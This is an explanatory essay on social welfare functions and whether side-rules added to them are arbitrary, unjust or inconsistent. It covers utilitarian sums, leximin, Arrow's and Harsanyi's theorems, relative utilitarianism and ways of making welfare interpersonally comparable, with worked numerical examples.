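# Do Social Welfare Functions Need Arbitrary or Unjust Side-Rules?

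## What is a social welfare function, and what is wrong with adding rules to it?

A social welfare function is a rule that uses numbers describing how well each person fares to rank outcomes for a society. Economists and philosophers use such rules to compare tax systems, public projects and other arrangements that help some people and harm others. The best-known rule adds up everyone's welfare and ranks outcomes by the total. Jeremy Bentham made that method famous in the late eighteenth century, and the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson developed the general idea of a social welfare function in the 1930s and 1940s.

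Simply adding up people's welfare sometimes ranks first an outcome that most people would call unjust. Theorists have therefore proposed side-rules, which are limits or weights added to a basic method to block such results or make the method usable. A side-rule might forbid certain sacrifices or give extra weight to people who are badly off. Critics object that side-rules are arbitrary, are unjust in their own way, or contradict one another.

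### From lives to numbers

Ranking outcomes this way requires deciding what counts as a person's welfare. Some theorists count only pleasure and the absence of pain, others the satisfaction of desires. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, use a broad notion of lifetime well-being that also includes health, length of life, liberty, accomplishment and good relationships. They distinguish this from what people prefer, since people can choose against their own good through ignorance, irrationality or concern for others. The definition of welfare affects how many side-rules a theory will need. If liberty is part of well-being, a person who loses liberty already has a lower welfare number, so a separate rule protecting liberty is less necessary.

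The next step is to put everyone's well-being on one scale, so that we can meaningfully say that one person is better off than another, or gains more than another loses. Theorists call these judgements interpersonal comparisons and disagree about how to make them. The last step is to combine the numbers. Three outcomes for a society of three people show how much the method of combining them matters.

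| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| C | 29 | 29 | 1000 | 1058 | 29 |

The utilitarian sum ranks outcomes by the unweighted total, *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ, where each *u* is one person's welfare. It ranks A above B because person 1 has 60 more units in A than in B, while the other two together have 50 fewer. Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person alone. It ranks B above C, even though the third person would have 970 more units in C and the other two would each have only one fewer. Leximin refines maximin by comparing the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. Maximin treats (30, 30, 30) and (30, 30, 40) as equally good, whereas leximin ranks the second higher.

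Many people would rank C first, B second and A last. The sum gives the order C, A, B, and leximin gives B, C, A, so people add side-rules to each to get the order they want.

### Principles for judging the rules

Theorists test rules like these against more general principles. Under the Pareto principle, one outcome is socially better than another if everyone is better off in it. The strong form of the principle also covers cases where some people gain and nobody loses. Under anonymity, swapping people's welfare levels does not change how good an outcome is, so (90, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 90) are equally good.

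The Pareto principle alone cannot rank any two of A, B and C, because every move from one to another makes somebody worse off. Combined with anonymity, it ranks C above A, because A is as good as (5, 5, 90) and everyone is better off in C than in (5, 5, 90). D'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, credits this combined test to the philosopher Patrick Suppes and notes that the sum and leximin both satisfy it. The disagreement is therefore over how to rank A against B and B against C.

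A third principle, the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, is also relevant to comparing A and B. A Pigou-Dalton transfer, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moves a fixed amount from a better-off to a worse-off person without reversing their positions. Under the principle, such a transfer does not make things worse, and under its strict form, it makes them better. If person 1 in A transfers 25 units to each of the others, the result is (40, 30, 30), which is better than A under the strict form. But B is (40, 30, 30) with ten units thrown away. Someone who ranks B above A thinks the more equal distribution is worth that waste, and neither the Pareto principle nor the transfer principle determines how much waste is too much.

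All the rules so far are examples of welfarism, the view that only people's welfare levels matter in ranking outcomes. The economist Amartya Sen argued against it with two stories, which d'Aspremont retells. In the first, a tax lowers a rich person's welfare from 10 to 8 and raises a poor person's from 4 to 7. In the second, a cheerful motorcyclist falls into a ditch, and his welfare drops from 10 to 8. A poor and miserable pedestrian, who did nothing to cause the accident, enjoys the sight so much that her welfare rises from 4 to 7. The sum and leximin both favour the tax, and because the numbers are the same in the second story, both also rank the accident above a safe ride.

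A side-rule that separates the two stories has to use information other than welfare. D'Aspremont shows that a ranking method must be welfarist if it meets three conditions: it works for every possible set of welfare numbers, it treats two outcomes as equally good whenever each person fares equally well in both, and it ranks any two outcomes by people's welfare in those two alone. Anyone who approves of the tax but not of the accident therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions.

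### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 what a society could decide without welfare numbers. His version of a social welfare function uses only each person's ranking of the options, not how strongly anyone feels about them. Majority voting is the obvious candidate, but the Marquis de Condorcet had shown in 1785 that it can produce a cycle with no best option. Suppose one person ranks *x* above *y* above *z*, a second ranks *y* above *z* above *x*, and a third ranks *z* above *x* above *y*. Majorities then favour *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*.

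Arrow's achievement was to show that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets it out, he laid down five conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always yields a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rate those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
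- No single person is a dictator whose strict preferences always become society's.

With three or more options and a finite number of people, at least two, no method meets all five.

The independence condition is the least obvious of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates it with the Borda count, in which each voter gives the most points to their first choice, one fewer to their second, and so on. In an election with fifteen voters and four options, *z* beats *x* by 52 points to 51. One voter then reorders the options but still ranks *x* above *z*. Now *x* beats *z* by 52 to 51, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer.

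Arrow deliberately excluded comparisons between people. Economists of the time had largely accepted Lionel Robbins's view that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind" (quoted in Sen (1999), *The Possibility of Social Choice*). In the example, if people prefer what is better for them, person 1 ranks A over B over C, person 2 ranks B over C over A, and person 3 ranks C over B over A. These rankings would be the same if C gave person 3 a welfare of 31 instead of 1000. A method that uses only rankings therefore cannot distinguish a trivial gain from an enormous one, or a poor person from a rich one. According to the Nobel Prize press release for Sen's 1998 award, nothing worthwhile could be said about inequality under the traditional approach.

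Sen examined what follows when the richer information is allowed back in. He proved that the impossibility remains if we measure how strongly each person feels but use a separate scale for each. Comparisons between people help. If we can say who is better off than whom, maximin and leximin become available and satisfy the counterparts of Arrow's conditions. If we can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, the utilitarian sum satisfies them too.

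Each rule depends on a different kind of comparison. Suppose nobody knows where persons 2 and 3 stand relative to person 1, so that adding 100 to both of their scores describes the same facts equally well. A becomes (90, 105, 105) and B becomes (30, 130, 130). The sum still ranks A higher by ten units, but maximin switches from B to A. Suppose instead that only the order of welfare levels has meaning, so that replacing every number with its square root loses no information. Maximin still ranks B above A, but the totals become about 14.0 for A and 16.4 for B, so the sum switches to B. The choice of what the numbers measure can therefore start a dispute over side-rules before anyone has proposed one.

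Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, reports that most social choice theorists no longer think interpersonal comparisons are the only respectable way to avoid the impossibility. The Borda count also avoids it, by giving up independence. Baccelli thinks the two approaches are more similar than they look, because a method that consults "irrelevant" options is in effect using them to make comparisons between people that independence would have ruled out. The Borda count treats the number of options a voter places between *x* and *z* as a rough sign of how much that voter cares.

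### The monster and the separateness of persons

Arrow's theorem gave theorists a reason to use welfare numbers. The complaint that using them leads to injustice comes mostly from two philosophers writing in the early 1970s.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Maximizing total utility then seems to require everyone else to give up everything for them. For example, the outcome (1, 1, 1000) has a total of 1002, far above B's, although two people have almost nothing left.

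Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that nobody can really imagine a life millions of times better than the best life we know, so the example has little force. But a critic can answer that the problem arises even without such a life.

Maximizing the sum of welfare directs each unit of resources to whoever gains the most welfare from it. A monster therefore only has to gain more welfare from each unit than other people do, and it could even be worse off than they are. For the same reason, as Sen points out, a person with a disability who gets less enjoyment from each unit of income would receive a smaller share, on top of the disadvantage they already have.

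Chappell argues in *Negative Utility Monsters* that the intuition may reverse if the monster starts out in massive suffering. One change takes welfare levels from (30, 30, 30) to (1, 1, 1000), and another takes them from (30, 30, −970) to (1, 1, 0). In both, two people lose 29 each and the third gains 970, so adding up welfare makes them equal improvements. Many people who recoil from the first change would accept the second, or at least hesitate to reject it. If so, they object less to adding up gains and losses than to who receives the gains, and giving more weight to the worse off might answer their objection without abandoning addition.

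Rawls (1999) makes the other, deeper objection in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. He starts with a single person, who can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. On his account, utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society. They imagine an impartial and sympathetic spectator who feels everybody's desires as if they were the spectator's own and balances them like a single person planning a single life. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

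If the 90, 5 and 5 in the example were three periods in one life, choosing A over B would be ordinary prudence, because the person would give up 50 units across two periods and gain 60 in the other. When the numbers belong to three people, the two who give up the 50 get nothing back. Rawls adds that nothing in the principle itself prevents the same arithmetic from justifying a loss of liberty for a few. Utilitarians answer that such violations rarely maximise welfare in practice, and that this is why firm rules protecting liberty are useful. Rawls thinks this makes liberty depend on how the facts happen to turn out.

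Rawls's argument undermines one way to justify the sum, which is to treat society as one large person. Rawls says this is the most natural way but not the only one, and grants that nothing in the argument at that point rules out that people choosing principles under fair conditions might still settle on some form of utility principle. A utilitarian who derives the sum from anonymity and other principles about how to treat separate people has not made the mistake Rawls describes, though the sum still leaves two people with 5 units.

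### Three charges against a side-rule

A reformer who accepts these objections might add something to the sum. The complaint against such additions combines three charges, which need different evidence.

A side-rule is arbitrary if nothing in the theory fixes it. For example, we could penalise inequality by scoring each outcome as its total minus *k* times the gap between the best-off and worst-off person. If *k* is 0.5, A scores 57.5, B scores 90 and C scores 572.5, which gives the order C, B, A that neither simple rule could produce. But any other *k* between about 0.12 and 0.99 gives the same order. The strong Pareto principle rules out values of 1 or more, since an extra unit for the best-off person would then fail to improve the score. Below 1, nothing said so far favours one value over another, and the choice can decide real cases.

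Rawls makes this complaint about theories that combine total welfare with equality and leave the balance to intuition. A formula may describe how a given person trades one against the other, but it does not show that the trade is reasonable. Rawls calls a theory that stops at the description "half a conception" of justice. In the same passage, he says the complaint could be rebutted by producing recognisably ethical criteria that account for the weights.

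One such criterion is separability, the principle that people whose welfare is the same in both outcomes should not affect how the two compare. The inequality penalty violates it. With *k* at 0.5 and a third person at 20 either way, (17, 17, 20) scores higher than (10, 30, 20). If the third person is instead at 1000 in both outcomes, the order reverses. A reformer who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the penalty that doesn't depend on the verdict on A, B and C. Blackorby and colleagues describe a family of rules that satisfy separability by transforming each person's welfare with a fixed formula and then adding up the results. Some of these rules favour the worse off. Separability therefore excludes many rules, but it leaves open how strongly to favour the worse off. Rawls concedes that every conception of justice relies on intuition at some point, so a critic who objects to arbitrariness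 should also show that a rival theory leaves less to intuition.

A side-rule can be well defined and still be unjust, because the rule itself wrongs someone. The clearest example is absolute priority for the worst-off, which chooses B over C and so denies person 3 a gain of 970 to save two others one unit each. To rebut the charge of injustice, a defender has to show that the person who loses out under the rule has no stronger complaint than someone else would have without it. For B against C, that looks hopeless if the strength of a complaint depends on how much a person stands to lose. It looks better if strength depends on how badly off the person is, though the two worst-off people are at 29 in C, only one unit lower than in B. The two standards also conflict over A and B, where the case is more balanced. Person 1 loses more by the move to B than either of the others loses by the move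 to A, but the others end up at 5 in A. Deciding whether a rule is unjust therefore requires an account of what makes a complaint strong, not just an intuition that its verdict is wrong.

The charge of inconsistency is the easiest to test. A side-rule is inconsistent if it yields cycles or contradictions. Many people would find it sensible to rank outcomes by the level of the worst-off person, but to use the total when the lowest levels differ by no more than one unit. This compromise also gives the order C, B, A. Suppose we add a fourth outcome, D = (28, 28, 2000). D beats C, because their lowest levels differ by one unit and D has the larger total. C beats B for the same reason. But B beats D, because their lowest levels differ by two units and B's is higher. This is a cycle, so a government that followed the rule could move from B to C to D and back to B, judging each move to be an improvement.

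Rebutting this charge requires a proof. A rule that gives every outcome a single score and ranks outcomes by that score cannot rank them in a cycle, so the inequality penalty avoids this charge, though it may still be arbitrary. For a list of principles without a formula, the defender has to show that at least one ranking satisfies them all.

Defending a rule against the charge that it is arbitrary can make it harder to defend against the charge that it is unjust. To show that a rule is not arbitrary, a theorist derives it from principles, adding them until only that rule satisfies them all. Sen calls this "an exercise in brinkmanship" because each new principle eliminates some of the remaining rules, and the theorist has to stop just before the last one goes. That last rule has the best possible defence against arbitrariness, but if it fails even one further demand of justice, no rule can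 satisfy both that demand and the principles already adopted.

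## How can different people's welfare be put on one scale?

A theorist can eliminate most ways of combining welfare without stating any principle of justice, by limiting which comparisons between people a ranking may use. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, reports that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if we can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of welfare, only weighted sums of welfare satisfy the counterparts of Arrow's conditions. Anonymity then makes the weights equal, which leaves the utilitarian sum.

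A two-person case shows why. Ann and Bob have welfare (10, 4) in one outcome and (6, 8) in another, so Ann loses 4 and Bob gains 4 in moving from the first to the second. Because welfare levels have no meaning, we can subtract 6 from Ann's numbers and 4 from Bob's in both outcomes. The outcomes become (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are equally good under anonymity. The same steps work for any two outcomes with equal totals, and the Pareto principle then ranks larger totals above smaller ones.

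If we can compare levels but not gains, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Comparing (5, 20) with (6, 7) is then the same problem as comparing (5, 1000) with (6, 7), or (1, 102) with (100, 101). A rule that picks the second outcome in one of these pairs must pick it in all three, so the size of anyone's gain or loss cannot matter. According to Roberts, a rule that also satisfies anonymity must rank outcomes by the welfare of whoever occupies some fixed position, such as the worst-off or the median. If worse-off people must also count for at least as much as better-off people, that position is the lowest one, and the result is maximin or its refinement, leximin.

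Roberts shows that a theorist who can compare both levels and gains still has a limited choice of rules. Suppose a rule treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Halving everyone's numbers and then adding 5 changes no comparison of levels or gains, but it turns (8, 14) into (9, 12) and leaves (10, 10) as it was. Doubling the numbers and subtracting 10 also leaves (10, 10) as it was, but turns (8, 14) into (6, 18). The rule must therefore treat all these outcomes as equally good. Anyone who would let one person lose 2 so that another gains 4 must also let one lose 4 so that another gains 8, however unequal the result. The rule cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also cannot treat a destitute society differently from a rich one, because adding the same amount to everyone's welfare changes no comparison.

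Roberts notes that if separability is also required, the only remaining options are to look at the worst-off, the best-off or the total. A rule that favours the worse off by transforming each person's welfare before adding it up needs a richer scale, for example one with a meaningful zero. The simplest remedy for the injustices of the sum therefore needs a stronger assumption about how welfare can be measured than the sum does.

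Ranking gains and losses by size also doesn't tell us how they add up. Suppose Ann gains more from having *x* instead of *y* than Bob loses, and Bob loses more than Carol. We still don't know whether Ann's gain exceeds the two losses together. To find out, we need another option, *z*, which Bob prefers to *y* by exactly as much as Carol prefers *y* to *x*. We can then replace Carol's loss with an equal change for Bob, and ask whether Ann gains more from having *x* instead of *y* than Bob would gain from having *z* instead of *x*. Roberts points out that the standard approach implicitly relies on such options. It applies the independence condition after welfare numbers have been assigned, although those numbers come from comparisons with options that the condition would treat as irrelevant.

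### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proposed building the scale from people's attitudes to risk. He used a kind of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced in the 1940s. A person's worst option gets the number 0 and the best gets 1. To place an option in between, we find the gamble between the best and the worst that the person considers exactly as good as having that option for certain. The option's utility is the chance of getting the best option in that gamble. If Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and finds an apple exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of a banana and a 40 percent chance of a coconut, an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her. People whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions rank every gamble by its expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

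Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises. Each person's ranking of gambles meets the consistency conditions, society's ranking meets them too, and society's ranking satisfies the Pareto principle for gambles as well as for outcomes that are certain. It follows that society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Critics dispute all three premises, especially the use of the Pareto principle under risk.

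*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, and Bob is fond of strawberries. The example measures the social value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where giving each of them a coconut scores 0 and giving each a banana scores 1. It does this with two gambles on a coin toss.

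| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann: apple, Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut, Bob: coconut |
| Separate | Ann: apple, Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut, Bob: strawberry |

In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each finds the gambles equally good, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good for society. Half the value of the apple and strawberry together therefore equals half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half the value of Bob's strawberry alone. Doubling both sides shows that the value of the two benefits together is the sum of their separate values.

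We still need the value of each benefit alone. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, society must follow Ann's ranking. So if *w* is the social value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, giving Ann an apple instead is worth 0.6*w*. Similarly, if *v* is the social value of giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut, and a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob, giving him a strawberry instead is worth 0.5*v*. The apple and strawberry together are worth 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*.

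Harsanyi's theorem gives a strong reason to add people's welfare, but its premises do not determine the weights *w* and *v* beyond making them positive and, on this scale, making them add up to 1. If both are 0.5, giving only Ann her fruit is worth 0.30 and giving only Bob his is worth 0.25. If *w* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.6, Ann's fruit is worth 0.24 and Bob's 0.30, so the ranking reverses. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a principle like anonymity would fix the weights, because swapping Ann's and Bob's welfare levels must then make no difference. But to apply that principle, we must already know when Ann is as well off as Bob.

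### Do Harsanyi's numbers measure welfare?

Sen raised another objection, which the economist John Weymark later developed. The consistency conditions concern only how people rank gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent such a ranking conveniently, but many other sets of numbers represent it equally well. The sum of these utilities may therefore not be a sum of welfare.

Suppose each person's utility in Harsanyi's sense is the square root of their welfare. The welfare levels (5, 5) and (10, 0) have the same total, so a utilitarian should be indifferent between them. But Harsanyi's sum is about 4.5 for the equal outcome and 3.2 for the unequal one. On this interpretation, his argument supports giving priority to the worse off rather than utilitarianism.

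In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, the word "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning that his numbers could fail to capture. She compares it to calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another. We can tell which package is bigger, but "twice as big" might refer to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Someone who decides to measure by side length makes the expression precise and is still talking about size. On her account, Harsanyi did the same for well-being, and then proved something about the quantity he had defined.

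Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several other definitions, each with its own assumptions. We could count the just-noticeable steps in pleasure between two states, which assumes that pleasure is all that matters and that a step is worth the same to everyone. We could ask how many years in a middling state are as good as one year in a good state, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. Or we could ask people to rank changes directly, for example by judging whether moving from a bad life to a middling one is a bigger improvement than moving from a middling life to a good one.

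Greaves prefers Harsanyi's definition to a physical measure, such as a count of brain states, because the definition comes from judgements about what is better for a person and so has at least some connection to how much a change matters. This argument works well against physical measures but is less decisive against a direct ranking of changes, which also comes from such judgements. Someone might judge two improvements equal in size and still refuse to risk one for an even chance of the other, and it is not obvious that this person misunderstands their own welfare.

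However, this dispute matters much less than its length suggests. Someone who adds up Harsanyi's utilities and someone who adds up the square roots of welfare will recommend the same policies if the two sets of numbers are equal, even though they disagree about whether to call those policies utilitarian. The weights do change what a society should do, and Greaves concedes that Harsanyi established only a weighted version of utilitarianism.

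### Giving everyone the same range

Relative utilitarianism fixes the weights with a simple rule:

1. For each person, give the worst available option 0 and the best 1.
2. Score every other option with the gamble method described above.
3. Add up everyone's scores, with equal weights, and choose the option with the highest total.

Everyone's scores then have the same range. The cap on scores rules out Nozick's utility monster, because even a being with an enormous capacity for enjoyment can add at most 1 to the total.

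Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, explain the approach with a closely related set of axioms. The crucial change is to Arrow's independence axiom, which makes every other option irrelevant when we compare *x* with *y*. In the weaker version, an option is irrelevant only if everyone regards it as equivalent to some gamble over the remaining options. If everyone thinks a compromise is as good as a coin toss between *x* and *y*, it adds nothing new, and changing which coin toss people think it matches should not alter how much each person counts.

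Dhillon and Mertens combine this idea with anonymity, a very weak monotonicity condition and a form of continuity, which prevents small changes in preferences from having certain sudden effects. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences. Börgers and Choo instead use separability, which requires the exchange rate between two people to depend only on those two people's preferences. This prevents a planner from protecting a minority by giving extra weight to someone with unusual tastes. Some people would want a planner to do that, so even this modest-looking axiom has ethical consequences. Börgers and Choo treat their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose and do not defend them as principles of justice.

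Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, give a shorter argument for weighting everybody equally. They add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises: if one person prefers *p* to *q*, another prefers *q* to *p* equally strongly, and everybody else is indifferent, society should be indifferent too. By Harsanyi's theorem, society ranks options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Because one person's gain in such a conflict is the same size as the other's loss, society is indifferent only if their weights are equal. If people's preferences vary enough, every pair of people has a conflict of this kind, so everybody has the same weight.

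The proof is valid, but the axiom assumes an answer to the disputed question. To apply it we must know when two preferences are equally strong, and Karni and Weymark measure strength on the scale from 0 to 1. They call this a normative assumption. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not, and they cite Robbins's view that such a postulate rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Their theorem therefore shows what follows from giving people an equal range, without showing that people have one.

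### Agony, mild tastes and a third option

Suppose a clinic can spend its last hundred dollars on either a painkiller for a patient in agony or music for a visitor who would mildly enjoy it. These are the only two options, and nobody else is affected. Relative utilitarianism scores each person's best option 1 and worst option 0, so the painkiller gets 1 for the patient and 0 for the visitor, and the music gets the reverse. The totals are equal, so the two options rank as equally good.

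A defender could reply that the list of options is too short. If the scale also covered outcomes where the visitor is in agony, they might give silence 0.99 and music 1. The painkiller would then win by about 1.99 to 1. This is a good reply, but it changes the rule. The scale now runs from the worst to the best life a person could have, and someone has to decide which lives to include. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, point out that if outcomes are amounts of income, there may be no best outcome, because more is always better.

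Adding an option causes a further problem. Ann gives *x* a score of 1 and *y* a 0, and Bob does the reverse. Then someone proposes *z*, which Ann finds middling and Bob hates.

| Option | Ann | Bob before *z* | Total before *z* | Bob after *z* | Total after *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| *y* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *z* | 0.5 | not rated | none | 0 | 0.5 |

At first *x* and *y* tie. Once *z* is added, *x* wins easily, although neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about *x* and *y*, and nobody would choose *z*. This happens because *z* becomes the bottom of Bob's scale, which shrinks his gap between *x* and *y* from 1 to 0.1. The weaker independence axiom does not prevent this, because *z* is not redundant. Ann regards *z* as equivalent to a coin toss between *x* and *y*, but Bob thinks it is worse than any gamble between them. Karni and Weymark acknowledge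 that a new option can reverse a ranking in this way and call it arguably unsatisfactory.

There is a case for the new verdict, because Bob's reaction to *z* is evidence about how much he minds *x*. Before *z* came up, we knew only that he preferred *y* to *x*, and now we know that this preference is weak compared with another of his. But we have learned nothing similar about Ann, whose preference for *x* over *y* might look just as weak if someone proposed an option that she loathed. A supporter of *x* could therefore win by adding options that only Bob finds terrible. Fixing one broad set of outcomes for all decisions would prevent this tactic, since adding an option to the agenda would no longer change anyone's scale. It would still be difficult to choose which outcomes belong in the set.

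### Variance, products and poverty lines

Another proposal stretches or shrinks each person's scores until everyone's have the same variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. This gives a single extreme option less influence on the scale. In the example, though, *x* still beats *y* after *z* appears. Ann's scores of 1, 0 and 0.5 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.41, and Bob's scores of 0.9, 1 and 0 have one of about 0.45. After rescaling, Ann prefers *x* by about 2.4 units and Bob prefers *y* by only 0.2.

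Variance scaling also depends on how many times similar options appear. If we list *z* twice under different names, the standard deviations become about 0.35 for Ann and 0.48 for Bob. One point on Ann's original scale is then worth about 1.35 of Bob's, up from about 1.1, although no new possibility exists. Relative utilitarianism at least avoids this, because a copy of an option cannot change anyone's best or worst. To repair variance scaling, we would have to decide how much each option should count, which is another side-rule.

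The Nash product ranks outcomes without comparing different people's units of utility. It subtracts a baseline from each person's utility and multiplies the results. Doubling all of one person's numbers, including the baseline, doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But moving the baseline alone can change the ranking. Suppose Ann and Bob are 4 and 4 above their baselines in one outcome, and 9 and 2 above them in another. The products are 16 and 18, so the second outcome ranks higher. If we lower Ann's baseline by 5, the products become 36 and 28, and the first ranks higher.

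The Nash product also fails both tests if the baseline is each person's worst option. The painkiller and the music each score 0, because each is someone's worst option. In the other example, *x* and *y* both score 0, but adding *z* raises *x*'s score to 0.9. A fixed baseline below all the options does better. If the patient is 0.01 above it in agony and 1 above it after treatment, relief multiplies the patient's score by a hundred, while music barely changes the visitor's. But the result then depends on how far above the baseline we place a life in agony.

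Fleurbaey and Zuber set the scale with judgements about fairness. They show that scoring everyone from 0 to 1 produces odd results when people differ in how much they dislike risk. Suppose utility is 0 at no consumption and 1 at a poverty line of 100. A risk-neutral person's utility rises in proportion to consumption, while a cautious person's rises with its square root. Near the poverty line, an extra unit of consumption adds 0.01 to the risk-neutral person's score but only 0.005 to the cautious person's. A cautious person just below the line therefore has a weaker claim to that unit than a risk-neutral person just above it.

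They propose instead to make an extra unit of consumption worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. If it is worth 1 there, it is worth about 1.11 to the cautious person at a consumption level of 81 and about 0.91 at a level of 121, while it is worth 1 to the risk-neutral person at every level. With this scaling, everyone below the line has at least as strong a claim to extra consumption as anyone above it, provided nobody likes risk for its own sake.

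This scale follows from the Pareto principle and a limited version of the Pigou-Dalton principle when Harsanyi's assumptions about risk hold and nobody is a risk-lover. The limited version says that a transfer from someone above the poverty line to someone below it does not make things worse if neither crosses the line. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that only sums scaled at the poverty line satisfy both principles. They also derive the same scale without ruling out risk-lovers, using two further judgements: that adding a person to a population is neutral at some level of consumption, and that when everyone faces the same risk, a society is worse off if its members are more risk-averse.

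On this scale, the best distribution leaves nobody above the line if there is too little to bring everyone up to it, and nobody below the line if there is enough. With scales from 0 to 1, by contrast, some combinations of preferences would lead a planner to give almost everything to one person.

But the approach cannot satisfy the full Pigou-Dalton principle. If the cautious person has 81 and the risk-neutral person has 49, both are poor, and a small transfer from the first to the second lowers the cautious person's welfare by about 1.11 per unit while raising the other's by 1. The sum falls even though the money goes to someone poorer. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that this conflict is unavoidable when people's attitudes to risk differ and the Pareto principle covers risky prospects. The weights also depend on where the poverty line is drawn, and moving it from 100 to 25 would halve the cautious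 person's weight relative to the risk-neutral person's. Still, people can give ethical reasons for where to draw a poverty line, which is much harder to do for a weight that depends on whichever option someone dislikes most.

### Looking for a common unit

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) ask when a planner could consistently treat people's utilities as measured in the same unit. In the simplest case, one more unit of some good raises everybody's utility by exactly 1, whatever else they have, so we can measure all gains and losses in that good. Caradonna and Raines extend the idea from physical goods to any systematic way of changing outcomes. A family of changes provides a common unit if a change of size *t* always raises everybody's utility by *t*, and if sizes add, so that a change of size 2 followed by one of size 3 has the same effect as one of size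 5.

They also show that, for smooth utility functions that meet a mild technical condition, a common unit exists exactly when at every outcome some small change would raise everybody's utility at the same rate. If Ann and Bob care only about their own shares of a fixed cake, no change benefits both of them, so no common unit exists. Utilities can also fail this test when people want exactly the same things. If one person's utility is the square of the other's, the same small change raises the two utilities at different rates, and the ratio between the rates varies from outcome to outcome.

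When a common unit exists, a planner who uses only the comparisons it supports, and who satisfies the strong Pareto principle, independence and anonymity, must add up the utilities. This resembles d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 result, which assumed that different people's gains can be compared. Caradonna and Raines give a condition under which that assumption makes sense. They do not claim that the resulting numbers measure how people feel.

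The same preferences often allow several common units, which explains some of the earlier disagreements. Consider gambles over sums of money where everyone prefers more money to less. One kind of unit is a shift of a fixed amount of probability from some prizes to others that everyone welcomes. Each such shift leads to a Harsanyi sum with its own set of weights, which is why the theorem leaves the weights open. A shift from the lowest prize to the highest gives relative utilitarianism. Another kind of unit is an increase in the chances of all prizes except the lowest by the same proportion. This leads to the Nash product, because multiplying utilities ranks outcomes the same way as adding their logarithms. If people's preferences are varied enough, every common unit for these gambles is one of these two kinds or a mixture of them.

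To show that the unit can affect policy, Caradonna and Raines describe three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2. The households spend 20, 50 and 80 percent of their income on the first of two goods, and the rest on the second. Reform A taxes the first good, raising its price by about 43 percent, and Reform B taxes the second, raising its price by about 59 percent. To a first approximation, both raise the same revenue. One common unit for these households is an equal proportional increase in everything they consume. In this unit, the combined loss is about 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, so the planner chooses A.

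Economists often measure welfare instead by how much money a household would need, at some fixed set of prices, to be as well off as it is. With prices of 2 and 1, the combined loss is about 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B, so the planner chooses B. The richest household spends most of its income on the first good, and this measure gives its losses about three times the weight of those of the household with the lowest weight. Caradonna and Raines show that these money measures fail their test, even though the measures use the same prices for everyone. They conclude that adding up the measures requires an ethical judgement from outside the theory.

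This is a good argument against assuming that money is automatically a common unit. It does not show that A is the better reform, because their definition allows other common units for the same households. One such unit is a fixed increase in the square root of a household's consumption of the second good. If we rescale each household's utility to fit this unit, the combined loss is about 0.75 under A and 0.66 under B, so the planner chooses B. Most people would find a proportional increase in consumption a more natural unit, but preferring it requires a reason that the test for a common unit does not provide.

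### How exact does the scale have to be?

Several defensible scales might still agree about a particular choice. Sen suggested ranking one outcome above another only when every acceptable way of comparing people supports that ranking. Roberts quotes Sen's remark that we don't need an exact scale to accept that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost.

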